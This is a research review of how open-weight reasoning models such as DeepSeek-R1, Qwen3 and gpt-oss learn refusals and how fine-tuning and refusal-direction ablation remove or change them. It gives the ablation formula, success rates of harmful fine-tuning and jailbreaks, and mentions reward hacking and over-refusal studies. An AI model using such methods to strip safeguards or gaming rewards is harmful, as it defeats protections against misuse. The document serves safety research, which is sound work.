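# Changing the refusals and values of open-weight reasoning models by fine-tuning and refusal ablation

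## Reasoning models, refusals and the two ways of changing them

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests and take certain positions, but the people who download the weights do not always want these refusals and positions. Re-alignment means changing a released model's refusals or values, including by adding or removing refusals.

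Many recent open-weight models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ and Qwen3, from Alibaba. These models (or the larger models behind them) gained much of their skill, and in some cases their refusals too, from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model is updated according to scores on its own outputs. Are refusals and values learned this way harder for outsiders to overwrite than those from ordinary instruction tuning, and what happens to the model's reasoning if someone does overwrite them?

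### Where in the text a refusal begins

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately after the user's prompt, so whether it begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" depends on what the network computed while processing the prompt. A reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, which special markers separate from the final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model's refusal can be determined at the end of the prompt, at any point in the chain of thought, or at the transition from the chain of thought to the answer.

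To test whether the chain of thought affects refusals, researchers had four open reasoning models each write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two chains combined and 0 within each. If the prompt alone determined how likely the model was to comply, fixing the chain would not change the spread of scores. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the spread substantially. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain fell to 0.003, although that model refused most of the prompts, so its scores varied little to begin with.

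There is older evidence from chat models that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base version of the model, which had received no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. When they instead supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

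To see how far into an answer the training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one at each token position. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the changed model's, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the changed model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. They found high values at the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower ones after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

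### How training produces a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. Each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and training adjusts the weights to make every token of y more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Formally, it minimises −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where π is the probability that the model assigns. To teach a model to refuse, a developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals. The model learns only from the situations in the examples, and Qi and colleagues note that nobody naturally writes an example in which an answer starts out harmful, then stops and refuses.

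Reinforcement learning (RL) differs from SFT in that the model generates the outputs it is trained on. A scorer gives each output y to a prompt x a reward R(x, y), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable in order to maximise the expected reward E[R(x, y)]. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical result, or a second model that judges whether an answer was safe. Because a reasoning model's output includes its chain of thought, RL can in principle shape the reasoning that leads to a refusal as well as its wording. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, aims to do this. An SFT stage teaches the model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it in its chain of thought, and an RL stage then uses a judge model to reward outputs.

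RL does not necessarily make refusals deep, because a reward can act only on text that the model generates. Qi and colleagues observe that once a model reliably opens with a refusal phrase, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises it for failing to recover from one. They were describing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was already commonly used to train ordinary chat models in 2024. "RL-trained" and "ordinary" models therefore differ in the amount and kind of RL they received, and a clean comparison has to specify what the reward was for.

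Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one. When it uses outputs, it is SFT on examples generated by another model. DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, using about 800,000 samples generated by R1, and applied no RL to the small models. A distilled model may therefore show refusals that RL produced in its teacher, even though it was trained only by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that such imitation can produce reasoning that has the form of deliberation without its full function. This matters because much of the research on open reasoning models uses the small distilled ones.

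### Fine-tuning and ablation

Anyone who has the weights can also use SFT, the first means of re-alignment. Fine-tuning teaches new outputs by example, so it can remove a refusal, add one, or replace one political answer with another. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the user trains only a small add-on update while the original weights stay fixed, and can later merge the update into them. Very little training can be enough. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful test instructions that it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six update steps. The fine-tuning changed the output probabilities most at the first few tokens, where safety training had also changed them most.

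The second means is directional ablation, which needs no example answers and no training. While a model processes text, each of its layers adds to a running list of numbers for every token, the activation, which one can treat as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The refusal direction, r, is the mean activation on requests that the model refuses minus the mean activation on requests that it answers. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1. Ablation then takes each activation h and subtracts the part of it that lies along r̂:

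h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

In a two-dimensional example, the mean activation might be (5, 5) on refused requests and (2, 1) on answered ones. The difference r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For an activation h = (5, 5), the product h·r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. The answered mean, (2, 1), has a component of 2 along r̂, and subtracting that also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two activations are now identical, so later layers can no longer respond to the difference between them. But the activation for the harmless request has changed too, which is one source of the collateral damage that later variants of the method try to limit.

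The user can apply this subtraction while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a software package for measuring what safeguards hold back, gives the permanent form. Every matrix W that writes into the running activation becomes W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so nothing the matrix writes has a component along r̂. Hobbyists named the result abliteration. The word now covers weight edits in general that stop a model from refusing, including some that don't use a direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares several of these edits.

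### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In each of 13 popular open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the paper identified a single direction that affects refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. Nearly all later work builds on this causal result, but it is unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, and they acknowledge that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

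Later work disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of requests, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Ablating the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

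But when Joad and colleagues added any of these directions to the activations, the model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together in much the same way. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets also suppressed refusals broadly. So a simple edit can suppress refusals even if refusal has a rich internal structure, and an attacker or defender can learn little from that structure about whether such an edit will work.

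*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces this concentration of refusal to monotonous training data. When SFT teaches a refusal, the learning signal from the first answer token at the model's last layer is Wp − w_r, where w_r is the target token's vector and Wp is an average over the tokens that the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data opens with the same token, w_r is always the same and the signals concentrate along one line. Labunets measures the spread of the targets by their stable rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially, and proves that it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening token. Identical openings give 1, and four equally common openings give 4. In his experiments, refusals tended to be harder to ablate when the openings were more varied. The experiments covered one model with a billion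 parameters, but the idea bears directly on RL because the variety of refusals in training may matter more than the training algorithm.

In reasoning models, the chain of thought is another possible explanation for refusal besides the single direction. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one distilled R1 model and concluded that its refusals depend partly on the activations and partly on the written reasoning.

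### Why people change models, and why others worry

Some users object to needless refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports on 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests, although all the requests were legitimate. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Other users object to political censorship. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other, mostly Western, models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics, but not on 100 questions about American politics. Still others hold different values from the developer. The worry is that an edit that lets a model help a security analyst also removes its protection against serious misuse, and that the developer cannot undo it. The *International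 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that users can modify open-weight models without developer oversight, and calls the technical means of reducing the risk immature. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It classed 25% of 1,643 applications that used such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, though a language model did the classification and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

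### Refusals, values and capabilities

A model refuses when it declines a request, while its values, in the sense that matters for re-alignment, are the positions and priorities that show in its answers. Either can appear without the other. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) asked 18 language model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though they engaged with the reasons that undermined the rule in 57.5% of cases, so their refusals were evidently separate from their judgement of the rule. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the status of Taiwan, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. In its chain of thought, the model asserted that Taiwan had always belonged to China. An edit that removes refusals has no refusal to remove in this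 case, because the model already answers.

Some apparent refusals don't come from the model's weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own online service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer, which suggests a filter around the model. Such a filter would not be included with the downloaded weights, and its absence is not evidence of how durable the model's training was.

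A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it refuses to. Dombrowski and colleagues measure capability and refusal separately. They record how often a model complies with dangerous requests, and they test its knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves, taking the most probable option as its answer even when the model would have refused. They multiply the two rates to estimate effective dangerous capability. If a model knows 60% of the answers, raising its compliance from 5% to 90% raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.54, even though the model has learned nothing new. Measuring the two separately also matters because an edit can remove a model's refusals but leave it answering everything in nonsense, which should not count as a successful re-alignment.

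### The question in testable form

Does more of a model's original behaviour survive if the model learned it through RL rather than SFT, given equal effort to change it and equal loss of ability?

Young's study shows how to hold these quantities constant, although it compares older and newer model releases rather than training methods. He gave every model the same prompts, the same nominal budget for searching for the best edit, and the same ceiling on KL divergence at the first token of harmless answers. He measured residual refusal, the share of test requests that a model still refuses after editing, on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. For a value, the corresponding measure would be the share of answers that still express the original position.

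Residual refusal depends partly on how often a model refused before editing. Suppose one model refuses 95% of the test prompts before editing and 19% after, and another goes from 60% to 18%. If the edited models refuse only prompts they refused before, the first still refuses 20% of those prompts and the second 30%. Young therefore also reports the share of originally refused prompts that the edited model still refuses. Counting refusals is error-prone, particularly when a program only searches for stock phrases. Effort is harder to compare between fine-tuning, where it means examples and update steps, and ablation, where it means search, so comparisons of effort are fair only within one method.

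The biggest problem with reasoning models is loss of ability. Young found that a low first-token KL divergence did not guarantee that a model kept its capabilities, and he ran his tests with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the first token begins a chain of thought that may run to thousands more, so a model could pass the KL check and still go wrong in its reasoning long before it reaches the answer. Tests for lost ability therefore have to include accuracy on long reasoning problems.

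The ideal experiment would train two copies of one base model to make the same refusals, one by SFT and the other by RL, until both refuse equally often, and then apply the same edit to each. Released models do not come in such pairs. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw refusal form abruptly in a distilled model and gradually in the RL-trained gpt-oss-20b, but they could not attribute the contrast to training alone because the first model has 8 billion parameters and the second has 20 billion.

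## Which open reasoning models learned to refuse through reinforcement learning

The training of open reasoning models ranges from distillation alone to RL for both reasoning and safety, as with gpt-oss-20b, although people often call all of these models "RL-trained". Developers usually explain in their reports where a model's reasoning came from, but they write much less about its refusals.

### Rewards for correct answers and rewards for safe ones

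The simplest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built as a forerunner of R1. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company applied RL without any SFT to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained on web pages and e-books. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the chain of thought between the right markers. A program checked mathematical results against reference answers and ran code on test cases. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

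The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and each answer i received a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. An answer that declined to attempt the problem would also earn 0, so training would discourage it as much as a wrong one. Requests for dangerous help don't come up, because there is no reference answer to check them against. The reward therefore doesn't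 directly encourage the model to refuse anything, but training on it may still change the model's refusals as a side effect, since it changes weights that they depend on.

Safety RL can use the same formula, with harmful requests added to the prompts and a judge that rewards safe answers more than unsafe ones. If the model complies in some of its 16 attempts and refuses in the rest, the refusals get a positive advantage. If it refuses every time and all the refusals earn the same reward, every r_i equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This resembles the limit that Qi and colleagues pointed out. Graded scores would rarely tie exactly, but the remaining differences might reflect wording more than safety.

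### The safety stage in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 by a longer route from the same base model. Guo and colleagues describe four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand chains of thought in a conversational style.
2. RL for reasoning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. The model from stage 2 generated about 600,000 of them, all on reasoning problems, and the developers kept only correct solutions. The other 200,000 covered matters such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came partly from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.
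4. RL again, with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and safety.

In the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again rather than continuing from the second-stage weights. The second stage therefore influenced R1 only through training on that model's outputs, and only the fourth stage applied RL directly to R1's final weights.

The documented safety training also took place in the fourth stage. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. It scored both the chain of thought and the final answer, whereas the helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer. The RL data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, 66,000 about helpfulness and about 80,000 reasoning problems.

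This stage included little safety RL. It lasted 1,700 steps, but the helpfulness and safety rewards applied only in the last 400, because longer training on such rewards risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers want. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier RL stage, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions of all kinds, so R1 probably saw only a fraction of the harmlessness questions.

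DeepSeek's own tests don't suggest that this stage made R1 unusually likely to refuse. On 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, an automatic judge classed 25.2% of R1's answers as unsafe and 5.6% as refusals, compared with 17.6% and 8.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. With jailbreaks (prompt wording meant to get round a model's safety training), the unsafe share rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. V3 also had RL, so these results don't compare RL with SFT, and jailbreaks change the prompt, not the weights. But R1's results do suggest that safety RL doesn't always produce robust refusals.

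The remaining 69% or so of R1's answers to the plain questions counted as safe because they engaged with the question and pointed out the risks. DeepSeek prefers such answers to refusals. In its multilingual test, it gives a safe answer 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0. Residual refusal, the measure most editing studies use, would not capture much of what R1's safety training was meant to achieve, because an edit could remove the warnings and leave the refusal count almost unchanged.

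The source of R1's political positions is less clear. Guo and colleagues say that the safety labels followed "predefined safety guidelines", which may or may not have covered politics. They also print the rules for the filter on DeepSeek's online service, which flags conversations using a keyword list and then has DeepSeek-V3 review them. One rule requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, but it does not show what R1 itself learned in training.

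### Small models that learned by imitation

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek trained them on the same 800,000 samples it used in the third stage of R1's training. The reasoning samples therefore came from a model that had not yet received any safety reward, so the distilled models are unlikely to have inherited refusals that R1 learned through RL.

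The distilled models may have learned some refusals from the data reused from DeepSeek-V3, although the report does not list safety among that data's topics. Some refusals may also have come from the starting models. The 70-billion-parameter model began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, while the other five began as base models. Two R1 distills may therefore have learned to refuse from different sources, even though DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the same examples.

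Qwen3-8B is also a distilled model, but Alibaba used a different method. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe two phases. In the first, the small model imitates text from a larger Qwen3 model. In the second, it writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the larger model's by minimising the KL divergence between them. As in RL, the model learns from text it generated itself, but the feedback is the larger model's probabilities at every token, not a reward for whether the whole answer was correct or safe. Learning from its own text could conceivably make Qwen3-8B's refusals more durable than those of an R1 distill, but Yang, Li and colleagues do not say in their description of the method whether the prompts included harmful requests.

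Alibaba's Qwen team skipped RL for its smaller models largely to save compute. It tested RL and the second phase of distillation separately on an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the imitation phase, using mathematics and coding problems. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The team used distillation for all the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. These are the sizes that researchers and hobbyists can most easily run and edit.

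### RL for general preferences

QwQ-32B and the two largest Qwen3 models were themselves trained with RL. Alibaba's Qwen team made QwQ-32B by applying RL to Qwen2.5-32B. According to the news article *Compact Reasoning*, the model first trained on mathematics and coding, with rewards only for correct final results. A shorter stage followed, with rewards from a general reward model and some rule-based checks. The team reports that this second stage improved instruction following, alignment with human preference and performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). If the preferences behind the reward model favoured refusing harmful requests, QwQ may have learned to refuse through RL. But *Compact Reasoning* calls the reward model "unspecified", and the announcements do not establish whether this happened.

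The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a fuller account of Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, but it has the same gap. Training began with SFT on long chains of thought generated by QwQ-32B. The next stage was RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. Another round of SFT then taught the models to answer directly when a user turns off the chain of thought.

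The last stage was general RL on more than 20 kinds of task. The stated aims were for the model to follow instructions and formats, use tools, handle specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents, and match human preferences for helpfulness, engagement and style. Refusing harmful requests was not a stated aim. Some refusals may have come from the reward model, which the team trained on human preference data, and others from the SFT examples or pre-training, but the report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

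Newer Qwen models can be both distilled and trained with RL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the Qwen3-VL family, which also handles images and video, with SFT, then distillation from a stronger model, then RL for reasoning and general behaviour. The outline of this recipe mentions human preferences but no safety training.

### Deliberative alignment in gpt-oss

The clearest case of refusals learned partly through RL is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in versions with about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the models learned to reason through RL methods similar to those behind o3, one of the company's closed models. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach them to refuse requests for content such as illicit advice, resist jailbreaks, and prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

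OpenAI had introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 for its closed reasoning models. To produce the SFT examples, the developers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant part of a written safety policy. If the request is for help forging a prescription, for example, the model might note in its chain of thought that the policy forbids helping with fraud, and then write a short refusal. A judge model that also has the policy discards poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. Because the prompts no longer contain the policy, the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules.

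In the RL stage, the model writes its own chains of thought and answers, and a judge with access to the policy scores the results. In OpenAI's original version, the judge was not given the chain of thought, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good but misled the reader. The reward could therefore shape the reasoning only through the answers. In contrast, DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's chain of thought.

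The method teaches the model to work out why it should refuse, so its refusals depend on more than a stock opening phrase. The gpt-oss models provide only partial evidence on whether this makes refusals harder to remove. OpenAI released only the finished models, so outsiders cannot compare them with a version that stopped after the SFT stage. OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the pre-training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. If an edited gpt-oss model fails to give a dangerous answer, it may not know the answer, so the failure doesn't show how durable its refusals were.

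### What each model can test

| Model | Source of its reasoning | Source of its refusals | Can it test whether refusals learned by RL last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL for correct answers | No safety training; any refusals come from pre-training or as side effects of RL | No, though it could serve as a control |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on an earlier RL model's outputs, then RL | Safety reward in the last 400 RL steps, possibly also SFT data | In part, but it had little safety RL and refuses rarely |
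| R1 distills | SFT on the same examples | Undocumented; possibly the starting model or reused chat data | No |
| QwQ-32B | RL for correct answers | Undocumented; possibly the general reward model | Unclear |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL for correct answers | Undocumented; possibly the preference reward | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B and other small Qwen3 models | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Undocumented; possibly the larger models | No |
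| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | RL similar to o3's | Deliberative alignment, by SFT and then RL | Yes, but not separately from the SFT stage |

Size also limits the choice. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is too large for most research groups to use. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and is the only small model here with documented safety RL.

R1 distills learned their reasoning by imitation, so how easily an edit removes their refusals doesn't show how robust refusals learned through RL are. Because the distills write long chains of thought, experiments on them can still show how written reasoning affects refusal or how an edit damages long reasoning. For example, Yang and colleagues found that refusals in a distilled R1 model depend partly on the written reasoning. Testing whether the same holds for refusals that RL helped produce would require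 a similar experiment on a model such as gpt-oss-20b.

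## What studies of weights and training dynamics predict

No released model isolates the effect of RL on refusals, but research on how training changes a model gives some reasons to expect durable refusals and some to expect fragile ones. Refusals that a model reasons out over hundreds of tokens may be durable, because no single point in the text decides them. They may instead be fragile, because RL changes a model so little that anyone trying to remove the refusals has little to undo. Both arguments start from measured properties of training, but their weak point is the step from those properties to durability.

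### Refusals that go deeper than the first few tokens

The case for greater durability begins with the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. Let h be a harmful answer to a prompt x, and h₁ its first token. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. An outsider then needs to restore only the first factor.

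A chain of thought could give the model many chances to refuse. Suppose it contains 100 sentences, and after each one there is a 5% chance that the model turns towards a refusal. The chance that it never does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An edit that cuts each chance to 1% raises this to 37%, and one that cuts each chance to 0.1% raises it to 90%. Having many chances therefore helps refusals survive an edit only if the chances don't all depend on something one edit can remove, such as a refusal direction that works the same way at every token.

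Qi and colleagues tested whether depth makes refusals last. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the deepened model produced harmful output 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. They then fine-tuned both models on six datasets and measured the share of harmful instructions that each model answered:

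| Data used in the later fine-tuning | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Depth protected the model well against harmless fine-tuning, but after each deliberate attack it still answered more than half of the harmful instructions. Some of the damage from harmless data came from starting the fine-tuning too abruptly. With a gentler start, the original model answered 3.8% of harmful instructions after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, instead of 23.4%.

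Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of a response without a chain of thought. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two given answers. A staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the effect persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens.

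Wording may explain better than depth why some refusals last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute fragility to stock phrases that have little connection with the request. They measured how hard different training targets push on a model's output weights. The push was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and only 7.3 for safe answers written for each request. The request-specific answers also lasted somewhat better. After safety training, harmless fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 86.5% when the safety training used stock refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% when it used request-specific answers. Models trained on "deep" variants of the data gave more harmful answers than those trained on the plain versions in eight of nine comparisons.

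This somewhat favours deliberative alignment, because a reasoned refusal is specific to the request. But Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of length, relevance and closeness to the model's usual output, and even their best refusals weakened badly.

A chain of thought could also restore a refusal that an edit removed. Even if the model no longer refuses at the end of the prompt, it may write that the request is dangerous, and everything it writes later depends on that text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this. Its experiments inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. When these tokens were inserted further into a harmful answer, their activations distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly. The distinction was much weaker at the answer's own tokens, however, so a model can carry this information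 without using it to refuse.

An ablation built into the weights affects every token of the chain of thought, so it could also block a refusal that the model rebuilds while reasoning. Experiments on reasoning models can measure how often this happens. Training on reasoning seems to change how models refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that such training produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in three models.

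### How many weights RL changes

The opposing case starts from evidence that RL appears to change few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights unchanged. For R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

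The RL updates were sparse but had nearly full rank. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and an update can have full rank even if it leaves most weights unchanged. For example, an update that changes only the three numbers on the diagonal of a 3 × 3 matrix leaves six of the nine weights the same but has the full rank of 3. Adding 1 to all nine numbers changes every weight, but that update has a rank of only 1.

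Directional ablation, in contrast, subtracts a rank-1 matrix from each weight matrix it edits, so it cannot return the weights to their values before RL. But its purpose is only to stop the model from refusing, which doesn't require restoring those values.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity comes mainly from training on text that the model was already likely to write, so it may not be specific to RL. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in one model, and ORPO, another method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, left 76.9% unchanged in another. When the researchers applied SFT to a model's own filtered outputs, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, but DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, with 68.8% of the weights unchanged without it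 and 69.8% with it. A developer could use SFT on text the model is likely to write by having it write refusals and fine-tuning it on the good ones.

The R1-Zero figure also says nothing about refusals specifically, because that model had no safety training.

Rounding accounts for much of the sparsity. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format whose gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so a change of 0.00002 is rounded away. Near 0.001 the gap is less than 0.00001, so a fixed threshold for detecting changes can miss a real one.

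Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a threshold that scales with each weight and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they used larger training steps, so that fewer changes were lost to rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models in a more precise number format and found no sparsity, with identical performance.

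### Whether a small update is easy to reverse

SFT and RL still differ in which weights they change. Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix by its strongest components and called the largest entries in the approximation principal weights. RL changed these less often than expected by chance, while SFT tends to target them. The researchers saw the same pattern in models trained with DPO to follow instructions.

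This suggests that refusals learned through RL might survive later SFT, if SFT mostly rewrites principal weights and RL stored the refusals in other weights. But Zhu and colleagues did not test whether anything learned through RL does survive, and there are reasons to doubt it. By their count, SFT changed more than 80% of all weights, so these must include many of the weights that RL changed. A refusal also depends on the whole network, and changes to the principal weights alter the activations that the other weights receive.

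A small weight update is not necessarily easy to undo. Anyone who has the earlier version of a model can undo an update of any size by going back to it, but without that version they have to change the behaviour some other way. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effects. In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in how much a network forgot during further training, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96%.

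### Why RL forgets less, and what it forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or RL, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL versions kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while the SFT versions lost a substantial part of it. With either method, the amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, less than in the image experiment.

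RL moves a model less than SFT does because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just generated. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, refuses in one wording 30% of the time and refuses in a second wording 10% of the time. RL that rewards both refusals equally tends to remove the compliance and keep the refusals in proportion, at 75% and 25%. SFT on examples that all use the second wording pushes that wording to 100%. The divergence from the original model is Σ q ln(q/p), where p is the old probability of each answer and q is the new one. It is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 for RL and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward reaches, of all the models that always pass, the one with the smallest such divergence.

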